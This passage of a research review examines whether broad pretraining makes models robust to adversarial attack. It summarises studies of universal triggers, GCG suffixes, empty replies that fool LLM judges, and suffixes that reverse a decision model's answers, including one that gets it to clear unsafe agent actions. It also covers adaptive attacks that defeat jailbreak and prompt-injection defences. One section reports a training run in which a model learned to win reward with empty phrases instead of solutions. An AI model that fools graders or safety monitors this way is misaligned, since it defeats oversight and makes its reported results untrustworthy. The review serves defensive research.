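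A suffix counts as evidence against robustness only if it leaves the correct answer unchanged and harms performance more than other text of similar length. It also matters whether the suffix would mislead a person, since text that misleads people as well as models reveals little about how models learn.

### Triggers against earlier language systems

Searches of this kind predate chat models. In *Universal Adversarial Triggers for Attacking and Analyzing NLP*, Wallace, Feng and colleagues (2019) used gradients to find short strings that pushed a model towards a chosen output regardless of the rest of the input.

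One of their tasks was inference, in which a model reads two sentences and decides whether the first implies the second, contradicts it or does neither. The researchers put a single word in front of the second sentence. On pairs where the first sentence did imply the second, adding "nobody" reduced one model's accuracy from 89.5 to 0.03 per cent. "Nobody" might confuse a human reader too, but "championship" should not, and adding that word reduced accuracy to 0.8 per cent.

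The cause was the training data, where certain words appeared mostly in contradictions. The triggers closely matched the words most strongly associated with the wrong label. Three words chosen only for that association, without any gradient search, each reduced another model's accuracy to below 4 per cent.

In the question-answering task, models had to mark the words in a passage that answered a question. The researchers put a short string containing a false answer at the start of every passage. The model under attack marked exactly that false answer for 32 per cent of "why" questions and 44 to 48 per cent of "who", "when" and "where" questions. The false answer worked much less often without the rest of the string. When the researchers cut each question down to its question word, the success rate rose to between 96 and 100 per cent, so the model relied heavily on finding a phrase of the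 right type in familiar surroundings.

These systems are poor evidence against the claim that broad pretraining makes language models robust, because each learned its task from a single dataset. Their word representations came from general text, but a chat model learns far more than that from pretraining. If anything, these systems show how models trained on narrow data learn shortcuts.

The study's third target, GPT-2, did have broad pretraining, but no safety training. A meaningless six-token string made it produce explicitly racist statements in 63 of 100 samples, compared with 2 of 100 when the prompt was only the name of the racial group that the string contained. The string also worked on a version of GPT-2 three times as large. Pretraining must be responsible for this behaviour, since GPT-2 had no other training. But GPT-2 learned to predict how web text continues, and a hateful continuation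 of a hateful-looking fragment may be an accurate prediction, so the output can be harmful without being a wrong answer.

### Irrelevant sentences in mathematics problems

Competence is easy to measure in mathematics. In *Cats Confuse Reasoning LLM*, Rajeev, Ramamurthy and colleagues (2025) looked for sentences that could follow any mathematics problem and mislead a reasoning model, which is trained to work through many steps before it answers. Reasoning models are slow and expensive to query, so the researchers searched using DeepSeek V3, a weaker model without this training, and then tried the sentences they found on the related reasoning model DeepSeek R1.

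Another language model proposed additions to 1,618 problems that V3 had solved. For 574 of them, it found an addition that made V3 give a wrong answer. Of these altered problems, 114 also misled R1. When the researchers checked the successful alterations by hand, only 60 per cent had kept the problem's original meaning, so many of the apparent errors were either correct answers to a different problem or responses to a problem with no clear answer. The researchers took three sentences from the alterations that didn't depend on the problem: advice about saving money, a fact about how much cats sleep, and a question suggesting a particular number as the answer.

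On a sample of 225 problems, R1's error rate rose from 1.5 to 4.5 per cent, counting a problem as failed if any of the three sentences caused an error. This tripling is weaker evidence than it seems, because the model had three chances to fail each problem. If the chance of an error on a single attempt is 1.5 per cent and errors are independent, three attempts without any of the sentences would produce at least one error on 1 − 0.985³, or 4.4 per cent, of problems. Real errors tend to recur on the same hard problems, which would lower this figure, but the combined rate is still a poor measure of the sentences' effect.

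Tested separately, one sentence doubled R1's error rate from 1.5 per cent, which means about three more errors in 225 problems. Another multiplied the rate by 1.7, and the third left it unchanged. If the study numbers its triggers consistently, the third was the sentence about cats, although the abstract states that this sentence more than doubles the chance of a wrong answer. A smaller model trained on R1's outputs was more vulnerable, with a combined error rate of 8 per cent, 2.8 times its baseline.

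Rajeev and colleagues compared the altered problems with the originals, but not with problems followed by other irrelevant sentences, so any irrelevant sentence might have done as much harm as the ones their search found. The sentence that doubled R1's error rate seems to have been the one suggesting a number, which might also influence a person, although the researchers didn't test this. The triggers also lengthened the models' reasoning. Replies grew by more than half in 28 per cent of cases for R1 and 26 per cent for OpenAI's o1, which raises the cost of an answer without making it wrong.

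R1 had broad pretraining, and the researchers attacked the whole model through its ordinary input, so they found a weakness in its competence. The weakness is small, since R1 still solved more than 95 per cent of the problems, whereas KataGo lost nearly every game to the cyclic adversary.

### Empty answers that judges accept

Much larger failures occur when language models grade other models' work. In one common training method, a judge model receives a question, the correct answer and another model's reply, and classifies the reply as matching the correct answer or not. The other model receives a reward for each reply classified as a match.

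Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge*, discovered a weakness in this arrangement when one of their training runs collapsed. The model had stopped solving problems and was writing only short phrases that announced a solution, which the judge kept marking as correct. As in Go, optimisation against a fixed opponent had produced an exploit, though here nobody had been looking for one.

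The researchers then tested ten empty replies on five sets of questions. Some were blank spaces or punctuation marks, and others were phrases that introduce a solution without giving one. The table shows how often various judges accepted the replies as correct.

| Judge | Average acceptance rate | Highest rate for one reply on one question set |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-70B | 80.6% | 95.1% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 66.8% | 90.9% |
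| GPT-4o | 14.6% | 53.6% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 12.6% | 31.0% |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 12.4% | 57.7% |
| o1 | 6.0% | 37.3% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, fine-tuned as a judge | 1.1% | 11.5% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, fine-tuned with empty replies as well | 0.1% | 2.9% |

No attentive person would accept these replies, because none of them contains an answer. The judges are otherwise good at the task. On 500 ordinary replies, agreement with human graders was 0.90 for GPT-4o and 0.88 for Qwen2.5-72B, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Punctuation and phrases such as "let's solve this" are common on the web, so the failure can't be attributed to strings that are absent from human text.

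The judges seem to fail because they solve the question instead of evaluating the reply. When Zhao and colleagues removed the question from the prompt and left only the correct answer and the reply, Qwen2.5-72B's average acceptance rate fell from 87.6 per cent to zero on school arithmetic and from 54.0 per cent to zero on competition problems. On a set of general reasoning questions, it fell only from 62.3 to 50.1 per cent. *Security in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026), a survey, describes a weakness that arises because judges tend to solve the question themselves, and that is worse in larger models. Such a judge might confirm that the supplied answer is right and accept the reply without checking it.

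On that account, the model can compare two answers but doesn't reliably do so when the prompt also contains a problem to solve. Training it as a judge helps a great deal. Qwen2.5-7B accepted the test replies 12.6 per cent of the time on average, and an earlier judge, made by fine-tuning it on 160,000 graded replies, accepted them 1.1 per cent of the time. Zhao and colleagues added 20,000 replies cut off after their first sentence and labelled as incorrect, and the rate fell to 0.1 per cent, although none of the ten test replies was in the training data. Agreement with human graders remained at 0.90. As with refusal, later training removed most of the weakness without any change to pretraining. But these figures come from the original ten replies, and KataGo's first repair also worked well until someone trained a new adversary against it.

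Stronger judges don't consistently fail less often. Within the Qwen2.5 family, the smallest model accepted the fewest empty replies, but it was almost useless as a judge. Acceptance rose in models with 1.5 to 3 billion weights, fell at 7 to 14 billion, and rose again at 32 and 72 billion. Having a judge reason before each verdict and taking the majority of five verdicts reduced the 72-billion-weight model's average acceptance rate from 66.8 to 50.9 per cent, but raised the 7-billion-weight model's from 12.6 to 40.4 per cent.

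### Suffixes that reverse a decision

Jev, a commercial typed decision model that TypeSafe released in September 2026, is a newer target. A developer supplies a text, a question and a set of possible answers, and the model returns a probability for each answer without generating any text. Developers use it to sort messages, filter content and check whether AI agents' actions are safe.

In *FlipJev*, Liu, Wang and Xiao (2026) searched for universal suffixes on nine collections of documents, each with its own yes-or-no question, such as whether a news item was about sport. They used only documents for which "yes" was correct and Jev gave "yes" a probability of at least 80 per cent. For each collection, they looked for one suffix that made Jev favour "no" on ten documents, relying only on the probabilities that Jev returned. They did not allow words related to the question's subject in the suffix,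 so it should not have changed the correct answer.

The researchers then added the suffixes to 264 documents they had not used in the search. Jev's answer changed from "yes" to "no" on 114 of them (43 per cent). It changed on none of the 264 when they had no suffix or ended with a neutral note. The share of answers that changed ranged from 10 per cent in two collections to 67 per cent in another. One suffix also reversed 90 to 100 per cent of the answers in five other collections, which had different questions.

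Ordinary tricks did not change any of Jev's correct answers in 10,240 tests, which used commands to answer "no", false corrections and forged copies of its own output. Those tests alone would have made Jev look robust, just as the weak searches of early 2023 made Vicuna look safer than it was.

Most of the successful suffixes are garbled questions about whether the negative answer is accurate, and they do not seem to work as instructions. When the researchers repeated the test, the original suffixes reversed 46 per cent of the answers. Changing "no" to "yes" or "false" to "true" reduced this to 3 per cent, and changing the order of the words reduced it to zero. When the researchers told Jev to treat the document as untrusted and ignore any instructions in it, the total number of reversed answers rose from 122 to 155. Liu and colleagues think the warning contained words that completed the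 pattern.

Such a suffix would be very unlikely to convince a person that a match report is not about sport, though the researchers did not test people. The model's reversals were often narrow, partly because the search stopped once a suffix had raised the probability of "no" above 50 per cent on the training documents. On average, the suffixes raised that probability from below 10 per cent to between 36 and 55 per cent, depending on the collection.

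In another test, Jev had to recognise unsafe behaviour in records of AI agents at work. A suffix that imitated a reviewer's note and cleared the agent of any wrongdoing made Jev accept 9 of 30 unsafe records. This suffix is weaker evidence of a blind spot, because a reviewer's false report could also mislead a person.

Universal text can also influence judges other than Jev. Liu and colleagues cite 2024 work by Raina, Liusie and Gales on texts that inflate the scores model judges assign. They also cite a 2026 study by Hongliang Liu in which adding one punctuation mark made Jev accept wrong answers it was grading. Zhao and colleagues found a similar failure in older models.

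### What kind of model is Jev?

The results on Jev count against the breadth hypothesis only if Jev had broad pretraining, which is uncertain. *Typed Decision Models* (Tang and Zheng, 2026) notes that TypeSafe describes Jev as "neither small nor an LLM" and has not published its architecture or training data. Jev can answer new questions about patents, court decisions and emails, so it has probably learned from varied text.

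Ordinary language models can do the same job. Li and Wagle (2026), in *LLM-as-Jev*, found that two open models worked well as decision models without further training, and *Releasing the Inner Jev* (2026) reports that open instruction-tuned models perform comparably to Jev. These results show that broad pretraining followed by assistant training is enough to produce such a system, but they don't show that TypeSafe built Jev that way. More direct evidence comes from Soor, Ghosh and Sur (2026), a study Liu and colleagues cite, which found that suffixes reduced the accuracy of open language models on several classification tasks.

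### The answer format and the pretrained model

Even if Jev did have broad pretraining, the fault could lie in how it turns what it has read into an answer. Liu and colleagues could check this because every request asked the same question in two formats, as a statement to judge true or false and as a choice between named options. The original suffix searches targeted the true-or-false format. In five of the nine collections, the suffixes reversed many true-or-false answers but none of the 150 choices about the same documents. For two of those five collections, a separate search against the choice format found suffixes that reversed 22 of 60 choices but only 2 of 60 true-or-false answers.

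If a suffix had stopped the model from understanding the document, both answers should have changed. These failures therefore seem to arise close to the point where the model produces its answer, much as a jailbreak can suppress refusal while the model still represents the request as harmful. But in the other four collections, suffixes found for the true-or-false format also reversed 13 to 46 per cent of the choices, and those reversals are harder to attribute to the format.

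Other decision models are also sensitive to how an answer is read out. Tang and Zheng describe a test with "yes" and "no" as option names, in which one open model changed its answers 19.5 per cent of the time and another 76.9 per cent. The more stable model used the full text of each option and the other used a single marker, but their underlying networks also differed, so the readout may not fully explain the difference. Tang and Zheng see the weakness as a new case of a familiar problem, because ordinary language models are also sensitive to the wording and order of answer labels.

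The clearest evidence that pretraining can be at fault comes from smaller models. *Exploring the Universal Vulnerability of Prompt-based Learning Paradigm* (2022) describes a search for triggers on RoBERTa, a language model pretrained on general text, before it was fine-tuned for any task. The triggers caused errors in classifiers that the researchers made by fine-tuning pretrained models. Across six tasks, three-word triggers from the more effective of two search methods succeeded 27 to 46 per cent of the time on average, compared with 4 to 21 per cent for three random words. Results varied widely around these averages. Because the search didn't use the classifiers' fine-tuning, the triggers must have exploited something the models had learned before it.

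Some of the triggers looked like leftover text from web pages, such as a row of button labels, and the study attributes them to unclean training data. In this case, the varied web text that was supposed to protect the model was the source of the associations that the triggers exploited.

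## Do broader data and larger models make attacks harder?

RoBERTa's triggers show that varied web text can create weaknesses, but the moderate version of the breadth hypothesis is that, across models, broader pretraining should make exploits rarer or harder to find. Most experiments that could test for this trend change the data's variety together with its quantity, its quality or the model's size.

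### Larger models without a defence

Size is the easiest of these factors to isolate. In *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness*, Howe, McKenzie and colleagues (2024) tested ten Pythia models, with 14 million to 12 billion weights, and several models from the newer Qwen2.5 family, with 0.5 to 14 billion. The Pythia models were all trained on the same corpus of about 300 billion tokens by the same procedure, so differences between them come from size and chance.

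The researchers fine-tuned the pretrained models on six tasks, each with two possible answers, using 20,000 examples per task. The models had to decide whether an email was spam, whether a film review was positive, which of two conversations had the more helpful assistant, which had the more harmless one, whether two passwords matched, and which of two words was longer. None of these tasks involves refusal, so a wrong answer is a failure of competence. In a seventh task, the chat versions of Qwen2.5 had to refuse harmful requests, and GPT-4o judged the replies.

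Three attacks each added a suffix to the input. The simplest tried random sets of ten tokens until one worked or the budget ran out. GCG also used ten tokens. BEAST built a 25-token suffix one token at a time, keeping the seven most promising versions at each step. The attack success rate counted only inputs the model had handled correctly before the attack. Each attack searched for a new suffix for every input, so the results show how easily a search can fool each model, but not whether one suffix would work on many inputs.

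Larger Pythia models were more robust on average, but not reliably. On film reviews, GCG succeeded almost every time against the smallest model and less than 20 per cent of the time against the largest. On spam, a model with 6.7 billion weights was easier to attack than one with 124 million. On the word length task, size made no difference. Size also seemed to help Qwen2.5 on the harmlessness task but not on spam.

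Robustness rose steadily with size only on the refusal task. Howe and colleagues think this is because the chat models had gone through safety training. The larger models also refused far more of the harmful requests when no suffix was added. The smallest Qwen2.5 model refused 56 per cent of them and the largest 98 per cent.

In an earlier version of the study, *Exploring Scaling Trends in LLM Robustness*, Howe, Zajac and colleagues (2024) looked into why the results were so uneven. They took copies of Pythia models saved at different points in the last tenth of pretraining and fine-tuned them from different random starting points. Robustness varied at least as much as it did with a tenfold change in model size, and most of the variation came from the choice of saved copy. Two such copies were trained on nearly the same text, so breadth can't explain the difference between them. The result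 suggests that pretraining affects how vulnerable the fine-tuned model is, though much of the effect may be luck. It also means that comparing one broadly trained model with one narrowly trained model would prove very little.

### What larger models learn from attacks

Model size helped more once the researchers began training the models against attacks. In each round of this adversarial training, they attacked some of the training examples, added the results to a growing pool, and trained the model on a mixture of attacked and ordinary examples. They then repeated the process with stronger attacks. On several tasks, the attack success rate fell from above 90 per cent to below 20 per cent within five rounds.

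Larger models needed fewer rounds to reach a given level of robustness, so they learned more from each attacked example. But each round takes more compute for a larger model, and the smaller models reached the same level with less compute overall. In the earlier experiments, for instance, eight rounds on a model with 17.6 million weights gave better robustness than four rounds on one with 44.7 million, and used slightly less compute. A small model trained against attacks was also more robust than a large model trained only on ordinary examples.

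Larger models were better at applying this training to a different attack. The researchers trained models against suffixes, then tested them with the adversarial string inserted 90 per cent of the way through the text. Large models kept most of their robustness, while smaller ones improved more slowly or stopped improving. When the string came at the beginning, no model was reliably protected, so even the largest had not learned to ignore irrelevant gibberish wherever it appears.

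Another transfer result changed between the two versions of the study. In the first version, training against random suffixes protected models with more than 100 million weights well against GCG but did little for smaller ones. In the second, the smaller models benefited more. The later test appears to have run GCG for 128 steps instead of 10, which may explain the reversal.

These results fit the idea that a better rule is easier to teach to a more capable pretrained model. They don't show that broader data helps, because all the Pythia models were trained on the same text.

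### Attack compute and defence compute

Howe and colleagues found a much more regular pattern when they varied the attacker's effort. If *p* is the attack success rate and *κ* is the compute spent on the attack, their results roughly follow

*p* / (1 − *p*) = *c* × *κ*ᵃ

where *c* and *a* are constants for a given model, task and attack. The left-hand side is the odds of success. Suppose an attack succeeds 10 per cent of the time, which is odds of 1 to 9. If *a* is 1, doubling the compute doubles the odds to 2 to 9, and the success rate rises to 18 per cent. If *a* is 0.5, the same doubling multiplies the odds by only 1.41, and the rate rises to about 14 per cent. Larger models often had a smaller *a*, so extra effort gained the attacker less. This comparison measured the attacker's compute as a fraction of the model's pretraining compute, which allows for the greater cost of running a larger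 model.

On the spam task, an attack using a millionth of a Pythia model's pretraining compute succeeded about half the time. Adversarial training that used a hundred-thousandth of the pretraining compute reduced the attack's success rate to less than 10 per cent.

The researchers asked how much compute an attacker needs to reach a 2 per cent success rate after the defender has used a given amount on adversarial training. They plotted the attacker's compute against the defender's on logarithmic scales. If the slope is *s*, doubling the defender's compute multiplies the amount the attacker needs by 2ˢ, so with a slope of 1 both would double.

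All the measured slopes were below 1. Suppose, for illustration, that the slope is 0.5, the defender has used 1,000 units of compute, and the attacker needs 10. If the defender uses 2,000, the attacker needs 10 × 2⁰·⁵, or about 14. The defender would have to use 4,000 to make the attacker need 20. After ten doublings, the defender would be using 1,024 times its original compute, and the attacker would need only 32 times its own. The measured slopes were even lower when the attacker used a method that the defender had not trained against.

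In *Will Scaling Solve Robustness?*, Gleave gave a more hopeful estimate that doubling the defender's compute would double the compute an attacker needs. Even then, he pointed out, the defender was using orders of magnitude more compute than the attacker. The slope doesn't capture that gap because it describes only how the two amounts grow relative to each other.

The comparison also omits an advantage for the defender, who trains the model once, while the attacker must repeat the effort for each new input. A universal suffix would remove much of this advantage, because the attacker could find it once and reuse it on every request where it works.

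Howe and colleagues also found that the balance shifted towards the defender as models grew. If this continued, attacking a large enough model would eventually take more compute than defending it. That prediction extrapolates from models with at most 12 billion weights and depends on deliberate defence, in this case adversarial training. Their results give little reason to expect that pretraining a larger model would by itself give the defender this advantage.

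### Why Pythia and Qwen2.5 don't test breadth

The study is also a limited test of breadth, since Qwen2.5's developers used 18 trillion tokens, 60 times as many as Pythia's. Attack success rose smoothly with the attacker's compute in both families, so the extra text did not produce models that could withstand a longer search. This is evidence against only the strong version of the hypothesis. To test the moderate version, we would need to know how much harder the extra breadth made the attacks, and the two families differ in too many other ways for us to isolate that effect.

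More tokens need not mean more variety. Qwen2.5's corpus is not public, and much of it is synthetic text written by larger models. Howe and colleagues suspect that this text gave the small Qwen2.5 models some of the robustness of large ones on easy tasks, which could explain why size didn't improve robustness on spam. If so, that robustness was in effect copied from larger models rather than a result of broader data. The two model families also have different architectures and vocabularies, so a ten-token suffix isn't quite the same attack on both.

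Comparisons within Qwen2.5 have a similar problem. Howe and colleagues estimate that the smallest model trained on all 18 trillion tokens and the larger ones on about 10.5 trillion, so the smallest model may have had the most data.

### More images, or better ones?

Research on images covers a wider range of training data. Zimmerli, Aczel and colleagues (2025), in *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness*, compared 36 image classifiers trained on between 1.2 million and 22 billion images. They shifted the colours of photographs, laid geometric patterns over them, replaced their backgrounds and added blur and noise. They also tested the classifiers on paintings, sketches and other renditions of familiar objects.

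If *x* is the number of training images, the average attack success rate, in per cent, roughly followed

55.53 − 3.16 × log₁₀ *x*

A tenfold increase in data was therefore associated with a fall of 3.2 percentage points, for example from 30 to 26.8 per cent. A similar equation for model size gave a fall of 13.4 points for a tenfold increase.

But the larger models also tended to have more training data, so each equation's estimate includes part of the other variable's effect. When Zimmerli and colleagues fitted data and model size together, a tenfold increase in data at a fixed model size reduced the rate by only 0.46 points, while a tenfold increase in model size at a fixed amount of data reduced it by 12.5 points. Moving from the smallest dataset to the largest, about an 18,000-fold increase, would lower the rate by 13.5 points according to the first equation but by only 2 points according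 to the joint one. Most of the apparent benefit of more data may therefore have come from larger models.

Careful selection of training data could make up for having much less of it. The most robust classifier, the largest in the DINOv2 family, had an average attack success rate of 10.3 per cent after training on 142 million curated images. The best SigLIP models came close, but used about 155 times as much data. At a given dataset size, models trained on images collected from the web were about 6.6 points more vulnerable than the others. These groups also differ in architecture and training method, so the data alone doesn't explain the gap.

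A closer comparison is between four versions of CLIP, a model that learns to match images with captions from the web. All four have the same number of weights. The table shows their average attack success rates and their rates for the lightest and heaviest versions of an overlay of circles.

| Training data | Average | Lightest circles | Heaviest circles |
|---|---|---|---|
| MetaCLIP, 400 million images | 27.1% | 23.2% | 83.0% |
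| MetaCLIP, 2.5 billion images | 24.3% | 18.8% | 77.3% |
| DFN, 2 billion images filtered for quality | 24.0% | 15.0% | 87.7% |
| Two web collections combined, 2 billion images | 18.5% | 11.6% | 69.8% |

The two MetaCLIP datasets differ mainly in size, and the larger one gave a modest improvement. The model trained on quality-filtered data did as well on average with fewer images, but it was the worst of the four under the heaviest circles. Zimmerli and colleagues suggest that the filter may have removed photographs of partly hidden objects. If they are right, narrowing the corpus created a weakness, as the breadth hypothesis would predict.

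EVA-02, the model trained on two collections, did best, and the researchers credit the combination of sources. This is the study's most favourable result for broader data, but it comes from a single model, which also has a different training recipe from the other three.

None of these tests involved a search for the alteration that would do the most damage to a particular model. Zimmerli and colleagues call the alterations attacks, but most are fixed patterns or random changes, and the paintings and sketches are a natural distribution shift. The results are therefore better evidence of how models handle unusual inputs than of how they withstand an opponent looking for a weakness. The researchers recommend repeating the work with gradient-based attacks.

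### Quantity and variety kept apart

In *On the Connection between Pre-training Data Diversity and Fine-tuning Robustness*, Ramanujan, Nguyen and colleagues (2023) pretrained image classifiers on datasets, changing one property of the data at a time. They then fine-tuned the classifiers to recognise 182 animal species in photographs from automatic wildlife cameras and tested them on photographs from cameras in other places. They measured effective robustness, which is the accuracy on the new cameras beyond what the usual trend would predict.

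The number of pretraining images affected robustness most. Pretraining on 25,000 images gave a clear benefit over no pretraining, even though the fine-tuning set was about five times as large, but pretraining on 5,000 gave none. Label detail mattered less. Merging 1,000 categories into 232 reduced robustness only slightly, and models pretrained on just five broad categories were still more robust than models without pretraining.

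When the number of images stayed the same, their variety made no measurable difference to robustness. In one test with 60,000 images in total, using four times as many categories gave the same robustness as using four times as many images in each category. Another test kept the broad categories fixed but drew the images from a third as many subcategories, as if a "dog" category contained fewer breeds, and robustness didn't change. Pretraining on objects also worked as well as pretraining on animals, even though the final task involved only animals.

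This is direct evidence against a simple link between variety and robustness, but it is limited. All the datasets were already fairly varied, and the researchers note that repeating a single image would certainly do harm. There may be a threshold beyond which more variety adds little. The kind of data does matter, since pretraining on artificial fractal patterns was much less effective than pretraining on the same number of natural images. The experiments also cover mainly one task and test only natural shift, and on some other tasks pretraining doesn't improve effective robustness at all.

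*An Empirical Study on Robustness to Spurious Correlations using Pre-trained Language Models* (2020) found that more pretraining data and larger models reduced dependence on misleading patterns in the fine-tuning data. But the training data's coverage still limited the gains, because the models did not extrapolate to unseen patterns, which attackers deliberately search for.

### Robust to the world but not to an attacker

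CLIP is a good test of whether robustness to natural shift extends to attacks, since its original training set contained hundreds of millions of images from the web. *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* (2021), which introduced CLIP, reported that the model closed up to 75 per cent of the gap between accuracy on ordinary test images and accuracy under natural shift. The paper leaves open whether the varied data or the use of captions was responsible. Most of the advantage disappeared when the researchers fitted a classifier to the full set of labelled images from ImageNet, the standard benchmark.

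*Benchmarking Zero-Shot Robustness of Multimodal Foundation Models* (Wang, Jia and colleagues, 2024) compares CLIP with classifiers trained only on ImageNet, using seven natural shifts and eleven attacks. The table gives accuracy on some of these tests for two pairs of models with matching architectures.

| Test | ResNet-50, ImageNet | ResNet-50, CLIP | ViT-B/16, ImageNet | ViT-B/16, CLIP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
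| Ordinary ImageNet photographs | 76.1% | 59.9% | 84.2% | 66.9% |
| Artistic renditions | 35.1% | 60.5% | 50.9% | 77.8% |
| Sketches | 22.2% | 35.5% | 38.1% | 48.5% |
| Attack built on another model | 54.4% | 53.2% | 78.9% | 62.7% |
| Black-box search (NES) | 57.9% | 30.5% | 75.5% | 42.8% |
| White-box search (BIM) | 0.1% | 0.0% | 0.7% | 0.0% |

CLIP did far better than the ImageNet classifiers on artistic renditions and sketches, even though it was less accurate on ordinary photographs. Under the black-box search, CLIP did worse. Its lower starting accuracy explains only part of this, since the CLIP version of ResNet-50 kept about 51 per cent of its original accuracy under that attack, while the ImageNet version kept about 76 per cent. The white-box search defeated every model almost completely. Attacks built on another model did no more damage to CLIP, relative to its starting accuracy,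 than to the ImageNet classifiers.

Wang, Jia and colleagues looked for duplicates and found that even the gains under natural shift may be partly due to overlap between CLIP's training data and the test images. That part of the gain would come from the training data covering the test cases rather than from the model learning better rules.

CLIP's broader training removed some weaknesses but added another. The researchers wrote the name of a wrong category several times across each photograph, such as "boathouse" on a picture of a bald eagle. CLIP was much more vulnerable to this than the ImageNet classifiers, with an average drop of 34.7 per cent. It had learned from captioned images to associate written words with the things they name, and the attack exploits that ability.

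These results support the limited version of the hypothesis, at least for images, and show that it can hold even when the moderate version does not. They don't isolate the effect of broader data, because CLIP and the ImageNet classifiers also differ in training method.

### The experiment that is missing

No published study seems to have pretrained language models on corpora that differ only in variety and then searched for adversarial suffixes against each model. Several studies have done part of this.

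*Beyond Scale* (2023) compares models trained on patents, on biomedical papers, or on a mixture of the two. The models in each comparison had the same size and settings and saw the same number of tokens. Performance on general web text improved as the measured diversity of the training data increased. This shows only that variety can improve average performance on ordinary text when the amount of data is fixed.

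*Facts in Stats* (2025) reports an even more controlled comparison, using small models and artificial text. The models started from identical weights and trained on data that differed only in diversity. The study tested them on unfamiliar inputs rather than attacks. The researchers also copied some of the weights from a model trained on diverse data, froze them, and trained the rest of the network on less diverse data. Copying one component still made the network learn faster, so part of the benefit of diversity lay in that component.

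*Synthetic Eggs in Many Baskets* (2025) includes adversarial prompts that combine 40 harmful instructions with jailbreak templates. However, it varies the diversity of synthetic fine-tuning data and does not vary pretraining.

Researchers could use the models in *Beyond Scale* for the missing experiment. They would fine-tune the patent, biomedical and mixed models on the same task, run GCG against each with the same compute, and compare how much effort each successful attack took. They would need to repeat the pretraining several times for each corpus because chance affected the Pythia results so much.

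## Which defences work, and how do current models stand?

Nobody has yet compared suffix attacks on models that differ only in the breadth of their pretraining, but current models offer indirect evidence. The best protected are far harder to jailbreak than models released a few months earlier. This improvement would support the moderate version of the breadth hypothesis if it came from richer pretraining, but developers have also added defences designed to stop jailbreaks, and these alone may explain it.

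### Filtering out improbable text

GCG's suffixes look like gibberish, and a language model can measure how improbable they are. The usual measure is perplexity. A filter takes the probability the model gave to each of the *n* tokens in a prompt, averages the negative logarithms, and raises *e* to that average:

perplexity = exp(−(log *p*₁ + log *p*₂ + … + log *p*ₙ) / *n*)

Suppose four tokens of an ordinary sentence have probabilities of 0.2, 0.5, 0.1 and 0.4. The average negative logarithm is 1.38, so the perplexity is about 4, as if the model were choosing between four equally likely tokens each time. Four tokens of gibberish with probabilities of 0.001, 0.0002, 0.0005 and 0.0001 have a perplexity of about 3,160. A filter that blocks anything above 1,000 would catch them. But if the gibberish comes after 36 ordinary tokens like these, the perplexity of the whole prompt is only about 8,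 so a better filter checks a few tokens at a time.

In *Baseline Defenses for Adversarial Attacks Against Aligned Language Models* (2023), Jain, Schwarzschild and colleagues tested perplexity filters on five open models. They set the threshold just high enough to let through every AdvBench request without a suffix. A filter that checked ten tokens at a time caught every GCG suffix. It also flagged an average of about 9 per cent of ordinary instructions across the models, and 16 per cent on one of them, which is too many for a product that refuses whatever the filter flags.

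Jain and colleagues then made GCG search for suffixes that also had low perplexity. When they favoured low perplexity as strongly as they could while keeping the attack effective, only 20 per cent of the suffixes passed the filter. They suspected that better search methods might do more, so this result may reflect a weak attack as much as a strong defence.

The perplexity filter relies on pretraining, since a model that has learned to predict ordinary text gives gibberish a very low probability. Without the filter, the same model answers the request. Pretraining provides the information needed to detect the attack, but someone has to add a rule that uses it.

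*Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) reports that a perplexity filter worked extremely well against unreadable attacks but poorly against readable ones.

### Attackers who adapt

A search for suffixes with low perplexity is an adaptive attack, meaning one designed to beat a specific defence. If a defence has not been tested against adaptive attacks, a low attack success rate may show only that it stops attacks that were not designed for it.

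In *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025), Nasr, Carlini and colleagues ran adaptive attacks against 12 published defences. The original studies of most of these defences had reported attack success rates near zero, but the adaptive attacks succeeded more than 90 per cent of the time against most of them. The table shows six of the 12. Some are meant to stop jailbreaks and others to stop prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that a model reads for someone else.

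| Defence | How it works | Success rate of adaptive attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt Sandwiching | Repeats the user's request after the untrusted text | above 95% |
| RPO | Adds a protective prompt found by automated search | 98% |
| MetaSecAlign | Trains the model on examples of attacks | 96% |
| Circuit Breakers | Trains the model to disrupt harmful internal states | 100% |
| PIGuard | Checks the input with a separate classifier | 71% |
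| MELON | Runs the model again without the user's request and compares its actions | 95% |

MetaSecAlign's developers had reported an attack success rate of 2 per cent on a standard collection of attacks. Against MELON, the success rate was 76 per cent when the attacker knew nothing about the defence and 95 per cent when the attacker knew exactly how it worked.

Human attackers did even better. Nasr and colleagues held a competition in which more than 500 participants collectively succeeded in every scenario, including a subset where an automated attack succeeded 69 per cent of the time. Many of the texts that worked were readable English, which a perplexity filter would probably let through.

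These results show that the defences can fail, but not how much protection they provide against an attacker with limited resources. Nasr and colleagues allowed attacks a large amount of computation, and they don't count a defence as secure if a cluster of processors can break it in a day. That standard suits the strong version of the breadth hypothesis better than the moderate one, which is about the resources an attack requires. A defence that makes an attack take a hundred times more computation provides some protection, even if it eventually fails.

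### Training against attacks

Ordinary training lowers a model's average error. Adversarial training lowers the average of the worst errors an attacker could cause. For a model *f*, it looks for the weights that minimise

the average over examples (*x*, *y*) of the largest value, over all *t* in *T*, of *L*(*f*(*t*(*x*)), *y*)

Here *x* is an input, *y* is the correct response, *L* measures the error, and *T* is the set of changes an attacker might make to *x* that leave *y* correct. If *T* were the set of all suffixes, training would need a new suffix search for each example.

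Zaremba, Nitishinskaya and colleagues (2025), in *Trading Inference-Time Compute for Adversarial Robustness*, point out that the developer has to choose *T* in advance, although nobody can list every jailbreak. They compare the result to "whack-a-mole", in which developers train against known attacks until somebody discovers new ones.

The other obstacle is the amount of computation required. According to Jain and colleagues, GCG needs 100,000 to a million times as much as a typical attack on an image classifier. Many developers therefore train on attacks collected beforehand. Nasr and colleagues conclude that this doesn't generalise, as researchers had already found with image classifiers. Searching for new attacks during training does make models more robust, but only to the kinds of attack covered by the search. KataGo was trained this way and still kept losing to new versions of the ring.

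### Disrupting harmful internal states

Some defences change how a model represents harmful material instead of teaching it to recognise particular attacks. Circuit Breakers, from 2024, trains a model so that the activations that normally lead to a harmful answer become unusable for continuing it. *AnchorRep* reports that Circuit Breakers stopped all 100 GCG suffixes built directly against the defended version of Llama-3. Nasr and colleagues, however, succeeded every time they attacked the same defence, so GCG is too weak a test to show that a modern defence works.

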